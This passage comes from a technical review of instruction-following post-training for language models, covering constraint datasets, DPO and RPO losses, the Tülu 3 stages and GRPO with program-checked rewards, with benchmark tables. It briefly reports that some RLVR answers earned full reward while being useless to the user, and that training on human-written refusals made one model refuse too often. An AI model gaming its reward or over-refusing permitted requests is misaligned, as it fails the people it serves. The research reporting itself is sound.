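| Conifer | 13,000 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| AutoIF | 10,000 | 47.1 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 60.4 |
| UltraIF | 10,000 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 42.2 | 59.5 |

The UltraIF model beats the ShareGPT model on IFEval by 10 points under strict scoring but only 4 under loose scoring, which disregards asterisks and extra opening or closing lines. Much of the strict-scoring lead therefore comes from responses in which the ShareGPT model met the constraint except for these additions. The two models were level on FollowBench.

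The team then increased the instruction data to 175,000 examples and added 20,000 for DPO. They reported that the resulting model matched Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Benchmark | Meta's Instruct | UltraIF, 175,000 examples | UltraIF, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 69.1 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| IFEval, loose | 74.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 68.5 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 51.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
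| InFoBench | 81.3 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| LiveBench | 57.1 | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| FollowBench | 63.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |

The two models' IFEval scores differ by no more than the sampling error. UltraIF was slightly behind on most of the other tests, and it trailed by more than 4 points by the third turn of conversations in Multi-IF, a multilingual extension of IFEval. It was also well behind in mathematics (68.0 to 80.8 on grade-school problems) and programming (55.5 to 65.2), but ahead on Arena-Hard, which is judged by a model (31.4 to 18.3).

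The comparison has two further weaknesses. An and colleagues took the scores for Meta's model from published results, and a difference in test settings could easily outweigh a gap of one or two points. The Tülu 3 team reported 80.6 for the same model on loose IFEval, more than 5 points higher. UltraIF also learned from answers written and checked by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model it was meant to match. The result shows that a base model can learn most of this skill from about 195,000 public-source requests, but only with help from a model that already has it.

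### Constraints or other changes

The amount of data had the largest effect in the UltraIF experiments. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 175,000 examples raised the strict IFEval score from 55.8 to 69.9, with the same model writing the answers. The larger set also drew on new sources and included multi-turn conversations, so the 14-point gain is not purely due to size.

FGIV has a similar problem. Each of its original instructions, or seeds, comes with several variants, so models trained on the full dataset were trained on about five times as many instructions as the control models, which used only the seeds. An ablation on Llama 2 7B Chat allows a rough correction for this. With 1,603 seeds and no variants, the model scored 56.3 on FGIV's own test. With 250 seeds and their variants, perhaps 1,300 instructions in all, it scored between 54.0 and 55.3 after instruction tuning. For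 a similar number of instructions, the variants were no better than ordinary examples. No such comparison exists for IFEval.

Using a stronger model to write the training answers explains less of the difference. In the FGIV experiments, training on GPT-4's answers to the seed instructions alone lowered IFEval scores for five of the six chat models. In UltraIF's smaller runs, using the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one to write the answers raised the strict IFEval score from 54.0 to 55.8 but lowered the InFoBench score from 81.9 to 77.8.

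Conifer's ablations suggest that the feedback mattered more than the constraints by themselves. These are single runs on Mistral 7B before DPO:

| Conifer data | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| All | 50.8 | 44.9 |
| Without feedback | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Random order | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Hardest first | 49.9 | 41.7 |
| Without format and number constraints | 48.6 | 44.9 |

Training on about 10,000 constraint-heavy conversations answered by GPT-4, without the feedback examples, raised IFEval by only 0.8 points, so extra data or GPT-4's general quality probably didn't produce the full gain of 7.4. The evidence for the easy-to-hard order is much weaker. Reversing it lowered IFEval by less than a point and FollowBench by about 3. On the FollowBench prompts with four or five constraints, random order scored 38.2 and easy-to-hard scored 35.6.

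In UltraIF too, checking the answers mattered more than adding constraints. Scores fell by 3.4 to 5.4 points without the test questions used to filter out bad answers, while adding constraints over three rounds instead of one raised them by at most 1.7 points.

Qi and colleagues found something odder. They trained their model in two directions, to write the answer $y$ from the instruction $x$ and constraints $c$, and to recover the constraints from the instruction and answer:

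$$L_{\text{forward}} = -\log P(y \mid x, c) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{reverse}} = -\log P(c \mid x, y)$$

The model trained in both directions averaged 54.5 on IFEval's four measures, compared with 52.1 without the reverse direction and 53.9 without the forward direction. A model that never practiced answering Crab's constrained instructions therefore did about as well as one that did. Learning to recognize constraints may be useful in itself, as Conifer's feedback also suggests, but all three scores are within sampling error of each other. The team also did not test the original answers without added constraints, so part of Crab's gain could come from good source data.

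DPO raised scores substantially even when the preference data had nothing to do with constraints. For a model trained only on ShareGPT, DPO with UltraFeedback raised both IFEval and FollowBench by 4.8 points. On FollowBench prompts with five constraints, DPO raised that model's score from 26.4 to 38.6, while adding Conifer's data instead raised it only to 30.5. Comparing Conifer after DPO with a model that had only instruction tuning would therefore attribute much of DPO's effect to the constraints. FGIV combines instruction tuning with DPO, but on FGIV's own test, either method alone scored within 2 points of the combination.

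*WizardLM* doesn't test the operation that adds constraints separately from the other five, so its gain with human raters could come from harder questions in general.

### Constraint types absent from training

Crab's scripts generated constraints on length, keywords and punctuation, all of which IFEval also tests, so its IFEval gain probably comes partly from training on the same types of constraint. Its weakness on FollowBench was in style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare. Qi and colleagues think this is because their source answers lacked stylistic variety, since the method can find only constraints that some answer already meets.

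Conifer offers better evidence of transfer. Its developers checked by hand that their 32 format and number constraints differed from those in the test benchmarks. A model trained on Conifer without these constraints still scored 48.6 on IFEval, which consists mostly of such rules, compared with 43.4 for the model trained without Conifer. Most of the gain may therefore have come from training on other kinds of constraint. However, this result comes from only one run, and the feedback examples may have included some format rules.

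Constraints derived from a finished text can also be too easy to teach much. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used a model to derive 39 constraints from each of 25 news articles. A second article, written without the constraints, already met 20% to 30% of them. Most of Crab's examples likewise yielded a language constraint, such as writing in English, which a model would normally do anyway when asked in English. FGIV's variants avoid this problem because an answer that suits the polite version should fail the casual one.

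Sharma and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the constraints in its full articles but only 48.4% in summaries a quarter as long. They interpret the drop as a sign of superficial compliance, in which a model works a constraint's wording into the text without building the article around it. A summary also leaves out legitimate details, so the true share of superficial answers must be lower than the drop suggests. The team tested finished models rather than training any, so it is still unknown whether training on data like Crab's encourages superficial compliance.

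Newer models seem to gain less from imitating constrained answers. In 2025 Ren and colleagues had a larger model answer their multi-constraint instructions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. Its IFEval score rose only from 73.9 to 74.5, while its score on CFBench, a broader test of constraints from real-life requests, fell from 47.0 to 43.0. Qwen had already post-trained this model, so it probably had less to learn from such data than a base model would. Gains from other training methods may not transfer either. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on program-checked constraints barely helped with constraints on the content or language of a single section.

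## Preference training on Llama 3.1: the Tülu 3 stages

Instruction tuning gives a model answers to imitate, while preference training gives it pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the Mistral experiments by Sun and colleagues, DPO on general preference data raised constraint scores even though the data had nothing to do with constraints. The Allen Institute for AI released the Tülu 3 models from every stage of training, along with the training data, which makes it possible to see how preference training changed models built from Llama 3.1 and what kind of answer it favored.

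### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts with comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a judge looks at two or more answers and marks one as preferred ($y_c$) and another as rejected ($y_r$). Developers then fit a reward model $r$, which gives any answer a single score, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the reward model predicts the judge's choice with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

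The developers then train the language model $\pi$ to write answers with high scores while staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the new model writes, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that has become 55 times as likely as it was at the start loses $0.05 \times \log 55 \approx 0.2$ points of reward. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward odd answers that the reward model overrates.

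The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the model in small steps to make the answers that scored better than expected more likely.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For a given reward, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

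where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the reward model's objective gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

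Suppose a user asks, in fewer than 15 words, what the council decided about Sunday opening. The training data contain this pair:

- Preferred (11 words): "The council put off its vote on Sunday opening until March."
- Rejected (19 words): "The council put off its vote on Sunday opening until March and asked staff for new figures on costs."

At the start, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so $u = 0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that a few updates change the log-probabilities as follows:

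| Answer | Start | After updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 words | −14.0 | −13.5 | +0.5 |
| 19 words | −24.0 | −26.0 | −2.0 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, $u$ is now $0.1 \times (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.25$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.25) \approx 0.58$. The weight on the pair's next update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.44. The better the model separates a pair, the less that pair influences training.

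The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.58 if the preferred answer had fallen by 1.0 and the rejected one by 3.5, so DPO can make a correct answer less likely as long as the wrong one falls further.

The loss has no term for the word limit, so the model could reduce the loss on this pair by learning to respect limits or just by learning to write less. It can learn the difference only from other pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred because the user asked for detail.

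For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

$$u = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

In the standard version, a small change on every token adds up to a large total in a long answer. Dividing the total by the answer's length removes this effect, which should reduce the tendency toward long answers when judges favor them.

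### What each Tülu 3 stage contained

The share of prompts written around explicit constraints grew from stage to stage. These are the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Size | Constraint prompts | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 939,344 prompts | 29,980 (3%) | mathematics (36%), programming (15%), chat, safety, factual tasks, other languages |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs | 96,212 (35%) | prompts reused from instruction tuning (43%), UltraFeedback (15%), real chatbot conversations (6%) |
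| RLVR | 29,946 prompts | 14,973 (50%) | grade-school and competition mathematics |

To make most of the preference pairs, the team had four models answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those with lower averages. In 19,444 pairs, one answer came from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model itself. Including such answers improved the average result, plausibly because they include the model's own mistakes.

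The choice of judge made little difference to IFEval scores, which ranged from 58.2 to 60.4 when five different models labeled the same 10,000 prompts.

The 96,212 constraint pairs came from three sources. The largest source took ordinary instructions and added constraints from IFEval's list. A second used real requests that already contained constraints. For the remaining 19,890 pairs, called "persona" pairs, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in an instruction, and an answer to the relaxed version became the rejected answer to the original. This is similar to how Yang and colleagues built the variants for FGIV.

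### Scores after each stage

The table combines results from Lambert and colleagues with IFBench scores from Pyatkin and colleagues. IFEval-OOD, a forerunner of IFBench, has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. The Tülu 3 team did not look at IFEval-OOD scores while developing the models.

| Benchmark | Instruction tuning | After DPO | Final (after RLVR) | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
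| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 | not tested |
| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in instruction-following. Its 8-point gain on IFEval is well beyond sampling error, but the further 1.3-point gain from RLVR is not. The team chose the final checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, which slightly inflates the RLVR gain. On IFBench's 300 prompts, neither stage's gain is convincing by itself, but the total gain of 8 points is probably real.

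DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval-OOD, which tests unfamiliar constraints, by 6 points, so some of what the model learned carried over. Including persona data in the instruction-tuning stage raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve the IFEval-OOD score, which was 17.6 with the data and 18.0 without. Both the persona data and the DPO data drew heavily on IFEval's constraint types, so the difference may come from learning from comparisons or from the wider range of DPO prompts, but the experiments do not separate these two explanations.

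Meta's model and the final Tülu 3 model started from the same base but have different strengths. Their IFEval scores are within sampling error of each other. Tülu 3 is 10 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, and Meta's model is slightly ahead on IFEval-OOD. Meta's model also leads by 38.5 to 32.7 on HREF, which compares answers with those of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, often using a human-written answer as a guide. However, another Llama 3.1 Instruct model judges most HREF tasks and may favor the style of its own family. Meta has not released its post-training data, so the cause of these differences is unknown.

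### What a preference label rewards

The benefit of DPO looks quite different at larger sizes:

| Size | IFEval before and after DPO | Meta Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 before and after DPO | Meta Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 72.8 → 81.1 | 80.6 | 12.4 → 33.5 | 24.2 |
| 70 billion | 82.1 → 82.6 | 88.0 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 33.4 |
| 405 billion | 82.4 → 85.0 | 88.4 | 30.4 → 49.8 | 38.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by about 20 points at every size, but only the smallest model gained much on IFEval. At 70 billion parameters, the IFEval-OOD score fell from 26.8 to 26.4. The larger models had less room to improve on IFEval, though Meta's scores show they had some. The 70-billion-parameter model's preference data also left out the persona pairs, which had clearly raised IFEval scores in tests at 8 billion parameters.

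In Tülu 3, instruction-following was one of four ratings that were averaged, so the other three could outweigh a broken constraint. Suppose an answer that exceeds a word limit gets 3 for instruction-following and 5 on the other ratings, an average of 4.5. A shorter answer that keeps to the limit but leaves out some detail gets 5 for instruction-following and 4 on the others, an average of 4.25. The longer answer then becomes the preferred one, and DPO trains the model to exceed the limit.

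Lambert and colleagues found direct evidence that preferred answers often violate constraints. They built more than 66,000 pairs by adding checkable constraints to instructions, then used a program to check the preferred answers, which GPT-4o had rated highest. Only about 26,000 passed, so roughly 60% broke a constraint. These labels were not necessarily wrong as comparisons, because the other answers may have been worse, but the model was still learning to imitate answers that broke constraints.

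Removing the failures helped surprisingly little. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs to a baseline mixture raised the IFEval score by only about a point and slightly lowered the average across all benchmarks. The persona pairs helped considerably more, so the team kept those for the final mixture, along with the unverified version of the other data. A correct preferred answer may matter less than a rejected answer that fails for a clear reason.

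Preference judgments often wrongly favor longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so longer answers alone probably don't explain Tülu 3's gains there, but the labels used in training have no such correction. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, describes discarding pairs in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter would probably also remove pairs that teach word limits, such as the council pair above, where the difference in length is what the model should learn.

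Developers can also build pairs specifically for the constraint. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes instruction-following pairs that people built and labeled by hand, and gives length control as a typical success. The team also found that using human-written refusals as the preferred answers to unsafe requests made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. These refusals had high perplexity under the model. Refusals that the model had written itself did not have these side effects.

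Developers can also change what raters look for. For the tutoring model described in *LearnLM* (2024), Google gave each conversation its own teaching instructions, such as not revealing the answer to a problem, and asked raters to label responses by how well they followed those instructions. *LearnLM* reports that RLHF on these labels worked much better than instruction tuning because the comparisons captured subtle differences in how a model interprets instructions over a long conversation. Education experts preferred the finished tutor to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on. The tutor's turns were longer, averaging 174 words against 130, but the team found no clear overall relationship between length and perceived quality.

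### How the two answers should differ

Even with accurate labels, developers have to decide which answers to pair. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, studied this with 48,000 prompts that combine 23 kinds of checkable constraint. Because a program graded every answer, they could control how good the preferred and rejected answers were. They varied three things:

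- Shared openings. Some pairs came from a tree search, which produces answers that begin with the same text and then diverge. These gave small but consistent improvements and made training more stable.
- Contrast. Pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, but a mixture of both often worked best.
- Difficulty. Moderately difficult prompts led to better results across tasks than very difficult ones, even when the test itself was complex.

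A shared opening might help because of how the DPO loss is computed. The first 11 words of the two council answers are identical and have the same probability in both, so they cancel in $u$. Standard DPO therefore acts only on the choice between stopping after "March" and continuing. If the answers had nothing in common, the same update would be spread over differences in wording that are irrelevant to the limit. Length-normalized DPO divides the opening's log-probability by two different lengths, so the opening no longer cancels completely.

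High contrast may help mostly because it brings in better preferred answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the result depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answer and less on the rejected one. This is hard to reconcile with the small benefit of verification in Tülu 3, although that test used only one dataset and also reduced the number of pairs.

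Good preferred answers are scarce for very difficult prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, Qwen-72B, met every constraint on 26% of the prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did so on 6%. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had only one constraint and 2% had five. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts, so adding models did not help much. As in instruction tuning, requiring a perfect answer therefore shifts the data toward easy instructions.

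### Making an imperfect answer correct

The preferred answer in a pair may be worse than the other in some respects. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first meets more constraints, but using it as the preferred answer also teaches the model to break E and F. One solution, proposed in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is to change the instruction until the preferred answer fits it.

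Their method, RPO, reverses the constraints that the preferred answer breaks. If E was "fewer than 200 words", it becomes "at least 200 words". The first answer now meets all six constraints and the second meets only D, so the gap between them grows from one constraint to five. RPO also requires a larger margin in the loss as the number of constraints on which two answers differ, $g$, increases. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(u - \gamma g)$, with $\gamma = 0.05$.

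The team tested RPO on Llama 3.1 Instruct models, so the results show what it adds to Meta's own post-training. SysBench tests whether a model keeps following a system prompt over five turns. KTO trains a model on answers individually labeled as good or bad, instead of on pairs of answers.

| Further training | SysBench, 8B | Multi-IF, 8B | SysBench, 70B | Multi-IF, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
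| DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| KTO | 63.3 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 75.6 |
| RPO | 67.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

Ordinary DPO helped a lot on SysBench, which resembles the training data, but had almost no effect on Multi-IF. RPO did better than DPO on both tests at both model sizes. Part of its advantage could come from having more training pairs, since RPO can make two pairs from any two answers that differ on a constraint, even if their total scores are equal. RPO's added margin may also have contributed.

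### Pairs that relate several instructions

A rejected answer may be right for a slightly different request. The 19-word council answer, for example, exceeds a 15-word limit but meets a 25-word one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) argues that a model trained on such an answer only as the rejected one may learn that the answer is bad in general. It proposes adding a reverse pair, in which the same answer is preferred under an instruction it satisfies, while leaving the DPO loss unchanged. The gains were clearest in multilingual, multi-turn conversations.

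*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, from August 2026, extends this idea to three relationships between instructions. A strong model changes one constraint so that the sets of valid answers relate in a particular way. If the original limit is fewer than 15 words, the changed versions might be:

| Relationship | Changed constraint | Which answers satisfy both |
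|---|---|---|
| Containment | fewer than 25 words | every answer valid for the original |
| Partial overlap | 10 to 20 words | those with 10 to 14 words |
| No overlap | at least 15 words | none |

When the original and changed instructions partially overlap, the method samples answers from every region. For the original instruction, the preferred answer might have 7 or 11 words, and the rejected answer 19. For the changed instruction, the preferred answer might have 11 or 19 words, and the rejected answer 7. Neither "shorter is better" nor "longer is better" fits all these pairs, so the model has to use the number in the instruction.

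A language model writes a separate program to check each constraint. The program has to run and get more than 80% of six test cases right, which means at least five, so some faulty checks could still get through.

The researchers compared several ways of building 12,000 preference pairs for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each score is the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint. The IFEval column uses only 108 held-out prompts.

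| Source of pairs | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Answers that pass or fail a check | 81.5 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| AutoIF | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Related instructions, from IFEval prompts | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| Related instructions, from IFBench training prompts | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

The related instructions did far better than simple pass-or-fail pairs, but their lead over AutoIF is less certain. Their IFEval lead, 88.0 against 84.3, amounts to four prompts, and the IFBench scores are practically equal. The best evidence comes from FollowBench, which includes constraints that no program can check. The related instructions raised the starting model's score there by 4 to 6 points, while AutoIF and the pass-or-fail pairs lowered it.

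### The quality of the instructions

An unclear instruction can also produce poor pairs. If a request to summarize "the text" comes without any text, every answer will be bad, and the model will learn little from the judge's choice between them. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions by quality and had Llama 3 8B answer each one several times. Better instructions raised the rewards of both the best and the worst answers.

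Better rejected answers help because DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-u)$. If the rejected answer is obviously bad, the model soon separates the pair, and this factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 when $u$ reaches 4. A more plausible rejected answer keeps the pair informative for longer.

Lee and colleagues therefore repaired weak instructions before building pairs. For each of 32,000 instructions, the model being trained wrote two answers. If the worse one scored below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the instruction on qualities such as clarity, completeness and specificity, and then rewrote it. The process could repeat up to three times. All the models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints:

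| Model and data for DPO | MT-Bench win rate | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no DPO | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original instructions | 39.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten instructions | 47.8 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, no DPO | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B, original instructions | 35.6 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B, rewritten instructions | 43.4 | 14.6 |

For the Llama model, rewriting raised DPO's gain on MT-Bench from 11.9 to 20.0 points and more than doubled its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Filtering the original data instead gave worse results than using all of it, with scores of 34.1 and 9.0. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the model generated new preference data over several rounds. In one such setup, rewriting left the MT-Bench win rate unchanged and lowered the win rate on another test by 2.7 points.

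These benchmarks do not test whether a model follows constraints, and rewriting instructions could make a model worse at following complex ones. Users often write long, untidy requests, and a model trained only on clear ones gets less practice with them. Human reviewers also found that only 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the original task.

### PPO and DPO from the same starting model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two algorithms from the same starting model on several preference datasets, reducing the larger ones to 60,908 examples. PPO was better on average, scoring 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 in programming and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Overall instruction-following was about the same, although PPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores were 3.4 points higher. The choice of data mattered more than the algorithm. According to the abstract,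 better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

Lambert and colleagues did not find an advantage for PPO when they repeated the comparison for Tülu 3. They trained an early instruction-tuned model on UltraFeedback with several algorithms and averaged its scores over their benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 51.8 to 52.9 |
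| Standard DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 46.8 to 57.3 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model, and its results varied by more than 10 points with settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate. One algorithm can therefore look better than another because its developers tuned it more carefully. In a later comparison with different preference data, PPO performed almost as well as DPO but took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team trained only one reward model for PPO and did not tune it, so PPO might have done better with more work.

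The rankings of these methods also vary across newer studies. Lee and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for both of their models, the reverse of the Tülu 3 result. In the August 2026 experiments with related instructions, DPO had a higher average than KTO for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but Huang and colleagues found that KTO did better on both of their benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the learned reward with a program that checks the constraints seems to matter more than the choice among these methods. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 checkpoints on the same constraint prompts, reinforcement learning with checked constraints gave higher IFEval scores than DPO.

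## Reinforcement learning with automatically checked constraints

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers that developers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes new answers throughout training and a program scores them. Tülu 3's final stage used RLVR on a mixture of mathematics and constraint prompts and raised the IFEval score by only about a point. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint on constraints alone, which raised its score by 11 points. However, some answers that earned full reward were useless to the person asking.

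### Prompts and rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues built each training prompt by appending one or more constraints to an instruction from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types. IFTrain's constraints include putting every word in square brackets, starting every sentence with the same word and copying a given passage. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The prompts need no reference answers, so training doesn't depend on finding a model that can already meet five constraints at once.

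For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward of an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, V(y, c_i)$$

where $V$ is the checking program's verdict and $w_i$ is the weight of the constraint. If every weight is 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints met.

### One group of four answers

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

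$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes four summaries of the council minutes. The user wanted fewer than 80 words, three bullets, both names and no commas. The table gives the advantages under partial credit, which counts the constraints met, and under an all-or-nothing reward.

| Answer | Constraints met | Advantage, partial credit | Advantage, all or nothing |
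|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 4 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Has a comma | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Has 95 words | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Has a comma and omits Tom Reyes | 2 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

With partial credit, the mean reward is 3 and $\sigma$ is 0.71. GRPO makes the correct answer more likely and the worst one less likely, and the other two have no direct effect. The all-or-nothing reward gives all three failures the same reward, although one of them failed only because of a single comma.

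*Demystifying OPD* (2026) writes out the quantity that GRPO then maximizes:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps the update small.

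Every token in an answer has the same advantage. When a summary fails because of one comma, the all-or-nothing reward also lowers the probability of its correct bullets. The model can learn that the comma caused the failure only over many groups, because commas appear mostly in failed answers, while bullets appear in both failed and passing answers.

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. For a pass-or-fail reward with $k$ passes in a group of $G$ answers, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the rewards as $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is zero when all the answers pass or all fail. If a model meets all the constraints in 5% of its answers, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing at least one pass, and a group of 16, the size Pyatkin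 and colleagues used, has a 56% chance.

Partial credit also helps. In a separate project on training agents, Surge AI reported that scoring each criterion instead of the whole task raised the share of tasks with any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) recommends another solution, which is to choose prompts that models sometimes pass. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *IFDecorator*. Training raised the model's strict IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7 when they filtered instructions by difficulty, but only to 79.1 when they left in the ones that were too hard.

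### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on 31,751 prompts, using the same checking programs for both. They started from two Tülu 3 checkpoints with 8 billion parameters, one from after instruction tuning and one from after Tülu 3's own DPO stage. For DPO, five other models wrote the answers, and each pair had one answer that met every constraint and one that did not.

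| Starting checkpoint | Benchmark | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, well beyond sampling error. On IFBench it leads by 3.4 and 1.3 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 3.6 points, so GRPO may have no advantage on unfamiliar constraints. A second round of DPO did not improve the DPO checkpoint's IFEval score.

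The comparison used the same prompts for both methods, but DPO learned from answers written by other models, while GRPO learned from the model's own. Guo and colleagues removed this difference by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 answers to each instruction. DPO on these answers gave an IFEval score of 71.5, and fine-tuning on the correct ones gave 72.1, both slightly below the starting score of 72.6. Eight rounds of DPO, with new answers each round, left the score at 72.6. GRPO reached 83.7 on the same set of instructions.

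DPO probably failed there partly because it had too few usable pairs. Only 20% of the 3,625 instructions, about 730, had both a passing and a failing answer. GRPO can return to an instruction after the model has improved, when a correct answer is more likely. But repeated DPO can do this too, and it gained nothing, so the reason for GRPO's advantage is not fully clear.

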